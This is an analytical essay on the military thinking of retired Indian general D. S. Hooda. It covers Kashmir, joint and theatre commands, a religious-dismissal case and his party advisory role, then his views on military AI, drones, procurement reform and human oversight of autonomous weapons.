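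Hooda's article does not discuss the conduct of the security forces or mention AFSPA. He treated the idea that the state was at war with its own people as a "narrative" that the government should counter with better communications. The UN human rights office argued in the same year that AFSPA denied victims justice. Hooda knew the problem first-hand from Budgam and Khrew, where jobs and a better information campaign would not have addressed the families' grievances.

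Hooda had advised the Modi government to leave contentious issues alone, but in August 2019 it revoked Kashmir's constitutional autonomy to integrate the territory fully with India. The violence had not ended, as the killings at Pahalgam in 2025 showed, but this does not prove that Hooda's slower approach would have worked better.

### Joint command of the three services

India's army, navy and air force each run their own regional commands. As head of Northern Command, Hooda had no authority over the air force units in the same area. In the 2019 strategy, he called for a Chief of Defence Staff, a senior officer to serve as the government's main military adviser, and for serving officers to take posts inside the Ministry of Defence. Together they would plan equipment for all three services. He wanted forces that could work together without wasting money, and he thought the existing structures,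 budgets and slow purchasing were holding up modernisation. He returned to the subject in *Security stakes must spur jointness*, a column in The Tribune's *Lt Gen DS Hooda (Retd)*.

The government has since created the post. Hooda deserves little credit for this, because military reformers had wanted such a post since the Kargil war of 1999.

The next step would be theatre commands, which each put all the forces in a region under one officer. General N. S. Raja Subramani, the current Chief of Defence Staff, considers them necessary for modern operations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Theatre Commands an Operational Imperative* (2026). But Rediff's *Theatre Commands* (2026) reported that they still lacked top-level approval in late October 2026. Carnegie India blamed the government for leaving the reform to the services, which had predictably fought over it.

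The most serious objection comes from the air force. In The Hitavada's *IAF fully committed to jointness, integration* (2026), Air Chief Marshal A. P. Singh said he supported integration but did not see it as a way of permanently dividing fighters between regions. He argued that commanders' ability to allocate critical assets centrally and move them quickly had proved decisive during Operation Sindoor. Hooda's own strategy lends this some support. He wrote that India's fighter force was shrinking and that it lacked refuelling and airborne radar aircraft, and a shortage of aircraft makes it riskier to tie them to one front.

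In *Theatre Command for India* (2026), Naik, a senior fellow at the Centre for Air Force Studies in New Delhi, adds that the United States built its theatre commands to run operations around the world. But he also lists rivalry between the American services and a series of botched operations among the causes, and Carnegie India's analysts see such rivalry in India too. Singh's objection concerns how much control a theatre commander should have. It does not affect most of what Hooda proposed in 2019, because a joint adviser and an integrated ministry do not require anyone to divide up the fighters.

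### Religion and the officer's duty

On 25 November 2025 the Supreme Court refused to overturn the army's dismissal of Lieutenant Samuel Kamalesan, a Protestant who would not enter the inner shrine of his regiment's temple for worship. Hooda defended the decision in *Religious rigidity can hurt military ethos*, an article in The Tribune. He argued that soldiers risk their lives because of loyalty and trust, and that in the Indian Army this trust depends heavily on the bond between officers and their men. Thousands of officers lead soldiers of another faith, and he warned that the damage would be devastating if many of them refused to join their soldiers' religious functions.

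Hooda admitted that he could not say "with any conviction" whether one officer's refusal could have such an effect. He also criticised the army for posting official pictures of senior officers' visits to religious places. In both cases, he thought an officer's faith should stay private.

Panag, who headed Northern Command before Hooda, reached the opposite conclusion in ThePrint's *Lt Samuel Kamalesan's dismissal for religious stand shows colonial mindset*. Kamalesan said he attended the parades and stood in the temple courtyard with his men, without shoes or belt, and asked only to stay out of the innermost part. Panag found no record of any soldier objecting. He noted that the navy and air force remain cohesive without compulsory religious parades. He thought the army should make attendance voluntary and could have moved Kamalesan to a mixed-faith unit instead of dismissing him.

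Panag's argument is stronger. Hooda's depends on harm to the soldiers' trust, and he offers no evidence of such harm in this regiment. He was also wrong to write that veterans had "universally" supported the ruling. Panag is a veteran, and another writer in The Tribune observed that the case had started a debate in both military and civilian circles.

### Party adviser and independent commentator

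Deccan Herald described Hooda's appointment by Congress as "a coup of sorts", and The Quint's *Rahul Enlists Surgical Strike Hero Lt Gen DS Hooda After Pulwama* predicted that it would put Modi on the defensive. Some readers commenting on ThePrint's report called it a gimmick and warned that he would become a pawn, while others praised him for keeping the army out of politics. Anonymous comments are weak evidence of his reputation, but the worry that he would be used is reasonable. He had shared a platform with Congress leaders during an election a month before he told parties to keep the army out of elections, and his value to Congress came largely from an army operation.

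Hooda also had admirers outside Congress. Devadas considered him one of the finest officers the army had produced, and reported that Omar Abdullah, a Kashmiri party leader who had criticised Congress that day, complimented Hooda on the appointment.

Hooda's own writing is better evidence than the claims of either camp. In *We need a consistent approach*, Hooda (2019) credited Modi's government with sending Pakistan "a very strong message" by bombing Balakot. He was leading the task force at the time. He repeated much of this in the strategy that Congress published, but also criticised the government for slow road building on the Chinese border and for a hasty citizenship bill. His defence of the army in the Kamalesan case is hard to read as an opposition argument.

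One change in Hooda's position does coincide with his work for the party. In 2018 he thought that India had little hope of isolating Pakistan diplomatically and that only military pressure would deter it. A year later he gave diplomacy and economic isolation a large part in the strategy, citing Pakistan's economic troubles and growing condemnation abroad. He was still recommending diplomatic and financial pressure in 2026, long after the task force had finished, so he had probably changed his mind and was not just writing what the party wanted.

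Readers can judge this for themselves only if they know that Congress commissioned the 2019 strategy. Delhi Policy Group's biography of Hooda omits the task force, and India's World's *D. S. Hooda* credits him with the strategy without mentioning Congress.

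## What does Hooda say about AI, drones and commercial technology in war?

Hooda thinks most of the technology for modern war already exists, and that India's armed forces are badly organised to use it. He argued this about artificial intelligence in February 2023, and later extended the argument to commercial technology and drones, drawing on the war in Ukraine.

### A plan for military AI

Hooda's fullest treatment of AI is Delhi Policy Group's *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Indian Military* (2023). He wrote it soon after ChatGPT appeared, when he could still describe AI as "narrow", meaning better than people only at tightly defined tasks. He warned that militaries without AI would fall behind, but said that it was not a "plug-and-play" technology, apart from some elementary uses. He listed six requirements:

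- **Data.** Military AI needs large amounts of clean data from the right terrain. Desert data will not help an algorithm meant for high mountains.
- **Interoperability.** Systems must be able to exchange data, so the army, navy and air force need common standards and linked networks.
- **Computing power.** Much of the processing has to happen close to the user, in the middle of a battle.
- **Security.** An enemy could probe the systems for weaknesses and corrupt the data they depend on.
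- **Ethics.** The military needs strict rules on how much autonomy to give a machine.
- **Expertise.** The services lack some of the necessary skills and may have to bring in civilians.

In 2019, the defence ministry set up the Defence AI Council, which the defence minister heads and which gives guidance, and the Defence AI Project Agency, which sets standards and reviews plans. Digital Watch's *India deploys AI to modernise its military operations* describes both as still guiding military AI work. Hooda called the two bodies reasonable steps but expected patchy results unless the armed services also changed.

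Hooda wanted the Chief of Defence Staff to oversee a joint AI strategy. He also wanted a new AI directorate at Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS), the joint staff of the three services. Its policy section would pick useful technologies and stop the services from duplicating each other's programmes. A data section would gather information that each service kept to itself, some of it not machine-readable. An acquisition section would approve expensive purchases and write rules to speed up buying. Hooda did not explain how the directorate would make a reluctant service share its data, which is a serious gap because the three have long resisted joint command.

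Hooda compared Indian and Chinese budgets. The ministry planned to give the project agency Rs 100 crore (one billion rupees, or about $12 million) a year for five years, and each of the three services was to set aside the same amount. He rounded the total of Rs 400 crore to $50 million a year. For China he used a 2021 Georgetown University estimate of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year, which is 32 to 54 times as much. Hooda wrote "more than 30 times", which matches the low end of that range.

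The two figures do not measure quite the same thing. India's covers only money earmarked for AI, so it would miss any AI work inside larger weapons programmes. China's is an outside estimate of research and procurement. Better accounting would probably narrow the gap but not close it. Both figures are several years old.

### Chess, Go and the commander's decision

Many AI systems are "black boxes" that produce answers without reasons a user can follow. Hooda noted that DARPA, the American defence research agency, was trying to build more explainable ones. But he warned that demanding transparency could stop a system from making the best decisions, and that AI would never have beaten chess and Go champions if it had behaved like a human player. He thought the military needed more debate to find the right balance. He also wanted ethical guidelines that were strict but did not "unduly" delay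 adoption while India's adversaries moved ahead.

The chess and Go example doesn't fully support his argument. It shows that a machine can win with moves no human would choose, but not that its reasoning must be opaque. A chess program can display the line of play it predicts, and a grandmaster can check that line without weakening the program.

An opaque system is also easiest to trust in board games, where the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board and neither can tamper with it, and a program can practise over millions of games with a clear result each time. Armies have few wars to learn from, and after a strike they may not know whom they killed. Hooda describes related difficulties in his list of requirements, saying that data from one terrain may be useless in another and that an enemy may tamper with it.

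His argument is stronger for narrow tasks such as aiming a gun at an incoming drone, where the goal is clear, speed matters and engineers can run thousands of tests. It is weakest for systems that recommend which people to attack.

RNA Media reported that India's Deputy Army Chief, Shinghal, has described that second kind of decision. A commander who hesitates over a machine's recommendation may let an enemy escape. If he acts and the machine is wrong, Shinghal asked, "where is the moral buffer?" He warned against blindly trusting recommendations that may not reflect conditions on the ground, and said that the commander remains responsible. This answers Hooda's point about performance, because even if a system is right more often than a human, the officer still has to judge whether it is right this time, and he needs some account of its reasons to judge that.

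*Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, from the Indian air power think tank CAPSS, shares Hooda's urgency about China but differs on what should come first, arguing that leaders must not let capability outpace law and ethical safeguards. Hooda's word "unduly" leaves open how long a delay would be too long, and for which weapons.

### Private companies and slow procurement

In *Harnessing Commercial Technology for Future Wars*, Hooda (2024) argued that private companies enabled Ukraine to keep resisting a stronger enemy. SpaceX delivered more than 30,000 Starlink satellite internet terminals in the first 15 months. Amazon supplied suitcase-sized drives for moving government data out of the country. Software from the American company Palantir combined satellite images, drone footage and ground reports, and Hooda wrote that it was responsible for most Ukrainian targeting by 2024. The number of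 Ukrainian firms making drones had grown from seven to about 200.

He saw that India could not simply copy this. The large American companies helped Ukraine partly because they had to align with their government's policy, and India has no companies of that size. He wanted India to rely on start-ups for cyber defence, AI and information warfare until it does.

The obstacle was the way India buys weapons. Hooda put the time from official approval of a need to delivery of the first system at three to eight years, with another three to five years to supply the rest. The technology might be obsolete by the end of those six to thirteen years. A small company with a working prototype may run out of money while it waits. Investors call this wait the "valley of death". State-owned firms, which face looser purchasing rules, still accounted for almost 80 per cent of Indian defence production.

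India's main scheme for start-ups is Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX). Gowri (2025) explains in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it connects the armed forces with companies, universities and research bodies to meet requirements that the services set. In 2024 its basic grant was up to Rs 1.5 crore, about $180,000, with larger sums under related schemes. Hooda counted 35 items bought through iDEX in six years, worth about $240 million, and called the amounts modest for a budget the size of India's. He also saw a possible conflict of interest, because the state-owned companies HAL and BEL were founder members of iDEX while competing with private firms.

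He proposed gradually reducing the role of HAL and BEL, staffing iDEX with full-time officers and technology experts, and listing every military start-up programme on one website. He also wanted a defence venture capital fund, financed by the ministry but with professional managers making the decisions. His model was In-Q-Tel, the CIA-funded investor in technology companies.

Hooda pointed to an American legal route for faster buying called Other Transaction Authority, which exempts agreements from normal procurement law. The United States used it to develop and field a mine-resistant vehicle in 90 days instead of the usual 18 to 24 months. But American soldiers were dying from roadside bombs at the time, and India would be using such a law in peacetime, when officials are under less pressure to take risks.

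Hooda concluded that a system led by private firms outperforms a state-led one, and that India's would be handicapped as Russia's was. His own evidence only partly supports this. He reported that Russia's production of military quadcopters had risen from nothing to 100,000 a month. About six months later, he described how Russian drones guided through fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot affect, helped drive Ukraine out of Kursk. Ukraine's government was also funding and organising its start-ups. A safer conclusion is that both countries learned to buy and adapt quickly during the war, and that Russia started late.

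India has since drafted a 2026 procurement procedure that, according to Janes, would change trials and quality checks, favour Indian designs and speed up purchases in fast-moving fields such as AI and drones. There is reason for caution about the results, because the defence minister had promised that 2025 would be a year of reforms, and Tarapore (2026) calls it the year of reforms "that wasn't" in *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy*.

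### Cheap drones in large numbers

In a spring 2025 column for The Tribune, *Drones are changing war and India must catch up*, Hooda wrote that "technology sans doctrine is of little use" and called for a comprehensive drone doctrine covering all three services. He argued that local commanders need more freedom to make decisions because constant aerial surveillance makes troops spread out and hide. The air force and navy would have to learn to operate crewed and uncrewed craft together. He also wanted specialised drone units, since simply giving drones to existing units would waste much of the drones' value.

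Hooda argued that long-range drones could make up for India's small stock of conventional missiles. He put the cost of a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses, at about $35,000, and that of a Russian missile such as the Iskander at about $1 million. He cited a count of 8,484 long-range Russian strikes from September to December 2024, more than 90 per cent of them by drone. At his prices, 7,600 Shaheds, roughly the number of drone strikes in that count, would cost about $270 million, while the same number of missiles would cost $7.6 billion.

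Comparing prices alone exaggerates the Shahed's advantage, because Shaheds are slow and, as Hooda says, often intercepted. It is fairer to divide the price by the share that get through. If one Shahed in ten reaches its target, each arrival costs $350,000, still about a third of the price of a missile that always arrives. But a Shahed's warhead is also much smaller. If one missile does as much damage as ten drones, 35 per cent of the drones must get through to match it on cost, and against a deep bunker small warheads may not be enough, however many arrive. Hooda's case is strongest for large or fragile targets, such as fuel depots and power stations, and for wearing down air defences.

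In *The real drone war is yet to come*, published in The Tribune after Operation Sindoor in May 2025, Hooda judged that India had come out on top but that drone warfare in India and Pakistan was "still at a nascent stage", although Indian officers had called the use of drones revolutionary. Pakistan sent an estimated 300 to 400 drones over 36 locations in one night, but most of its drones in the conflict were unarmed. India's strikes were precise but relied mainly on specialised drones such as the Harop, which cost about $700,000 each. For that price an army could buy 20 Shaheds or 1,400 of the $500 drones that soldiers fly in Ukraine. Hooda argued that scale was changing war more than technology was. He wanted India to buy cheap drones in bulk, mainly for the army, and to develop its own long-range ones.

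Stockpiled drones could become useless as jammers improve. In 2024 Hooda reported that Russian jamming had cut the hit rate of Ukraine's small attack drones to between 30 and 50 per cent. Factories that can change a design quickly may therefore be more useful than a peacetime stock of a million drones. Hooda called for faster development and more production capacity, but he did not discuss how well cheap quadcopters would fly in the thin, cold air of Ladakh, where he once commanded.

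The army has moved in the direction he wanted. In The Times of India's *Indian Army prepared for both short and intense conflicts* (2026), then army chief General Upendra Dwivedi said that drones were going into every formation and that lessons from Sindoor had entered army doctrine. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, links Dwivedi's drone programme to new formations that include Ashni platoons and Shaktibaan regiments. The army seems to be creating specialised units while also distributing drones more widely, which fits both of Hooda's columns.

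### The plans of March 2026

On 10 March 2026 the defence minister released Defence Forces Vision 2047, a long-term plan whose recommendations include a data force, a drone force and a cognitive warfare action force. Hooda assessed it in a Hindustan Times column, *Compass to reshape India's military future* (2026), and then in a longer brief for Delhi Policy Group. He thought the plan's diagnosis was broadly right but doubted that India would carry the plan out. He pointed out that the government had approved an Indian Defence University in 2010, but the bill to create it was still awaiting approval from the cabinet and parliament.

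He set four tests: the services must really fight and plan together, absorb AI and autonomous systems quickly, get what they need from Indian industry, and base their doctrine on Indian conditions. A critic in ThePrint was more pessimistic and expected the plan to sink into "the quagmire of the existing system" because India has no formal national security strategy to guide it.

Hooda's main complaint had hardly changed since 2023, but he had shifted on two points. In 2023 he wrote that people still disagreed over whether AI's effect on war would be evolutionary or revolutionary. He used the same question as the headline of a later column in The Tribune, "Evolutionary or revolutionary — Visualising the digital battlefield", and in spring 2025 he said the debate over drones was still unsettled. By March 2026 he stated as fact that the character of conflict was being "fundamentally transformed".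 He had also become more willing to import weapons. After years of urging India to build its own technology, he warned that self-reliance must not become "a rigid slogan" that delays weapons India cannot make.

A week after the release of Vision 2047, Pubby (2026) reported on a new AI policy for all three services, in the Economic Times article *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare*. HQ IDS had drawn up the policy, as Hooda had wanted. It accepts lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, along with drone swarms and AI-powered cyber operations. It promises to keep "meaningful human oversight".

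In a short review, *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, Bose, a research intern at Security Risks Asia, describes a policy that covers much of Hooda's 2023 list, including data, networks, computing, training and ethics. Bose finds little detail on timelines, budgets or ways to measure progress, and wants more on attacks that manipulate algorithms. Hooda had discussed both funding and corrupted data three years earlier. The review does not mention an AI directorate.

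None of this shows that Hooda influenced the policy. HQ IDS's *Primer on AI for Armed Forces* (2020), published three years before his brief, had sections on forming an AI policy, building capacity, training people and developing lethal AI systems.

In October 2026 HQ IDS signed an agreement with the Indian AI company Sarvam. According to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026), the services will share foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and software for building AI agents, so that each can learn from the others' projects. The agreement goes well beyond the narrow AI that Hooda described in 2023 and could meet his demands for interoperability and partnership with industry. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists research, training and decision support among its areas of work. The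 agreement is a memorandum of understanding, so its value depends on the projects that follow.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear forces

Hooda has said less about where human control must remain. In 2023 he called the need to keep humans in the decision loop an obvious ethical issue, but he did not say which decisions a human must make. His 2023 and 2024 briefs, his two drone columns and his March 2026 column neither call for nor oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. They also do not discuss people losing control of an AI system or the use of AI in nuclear decisions. The nuclear omission is notable because he was once responsible for the readiness of India's land-based nuclear forces, but his views cannot be inferred from it.

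India's government prefers voluntary commitments with human accountability, according to *India and the Global LAWS Debates* (Pradhan, 2025). In October 2026 an Indian member of parliament told a UN committee that India had a framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*. Hooda's wish for strict guidelines without undue delay is compatible with this approach, but also with supporting a treaty.

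It is hard to say what "oversight" requires. Takshashila Institution's *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms* (2025) notes that governments agree meaningful human control is important but still dispute its definition. It could mean that a person approves each strike, monitors each strike and can stop it, or only sets the limits beforehand. At a conference session in February 2026, reported in Samvada World's *AI as India's Next Force Multiplier*, a panel that included senior Indian officers said that AI should not make decisions independently. The report that the new policy accepted weapons able to do so came a month later. Shivane (2026), another retired Indian general, insists on distinguishing automation from autonomy and warns of escalation that no single country could stop.

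In his Ukraine brief, Hooda described the effect of Russian jamming and then cited a prediction that AI-operated drones could hit their targets about 80 per cent of the time. Such a drone can keep following its target after jamming has cut the link to its operator, but the operator can then no longer call off the attack. Hooda treated the higher hit rate as a military advantage and did not discuss this loss of control.
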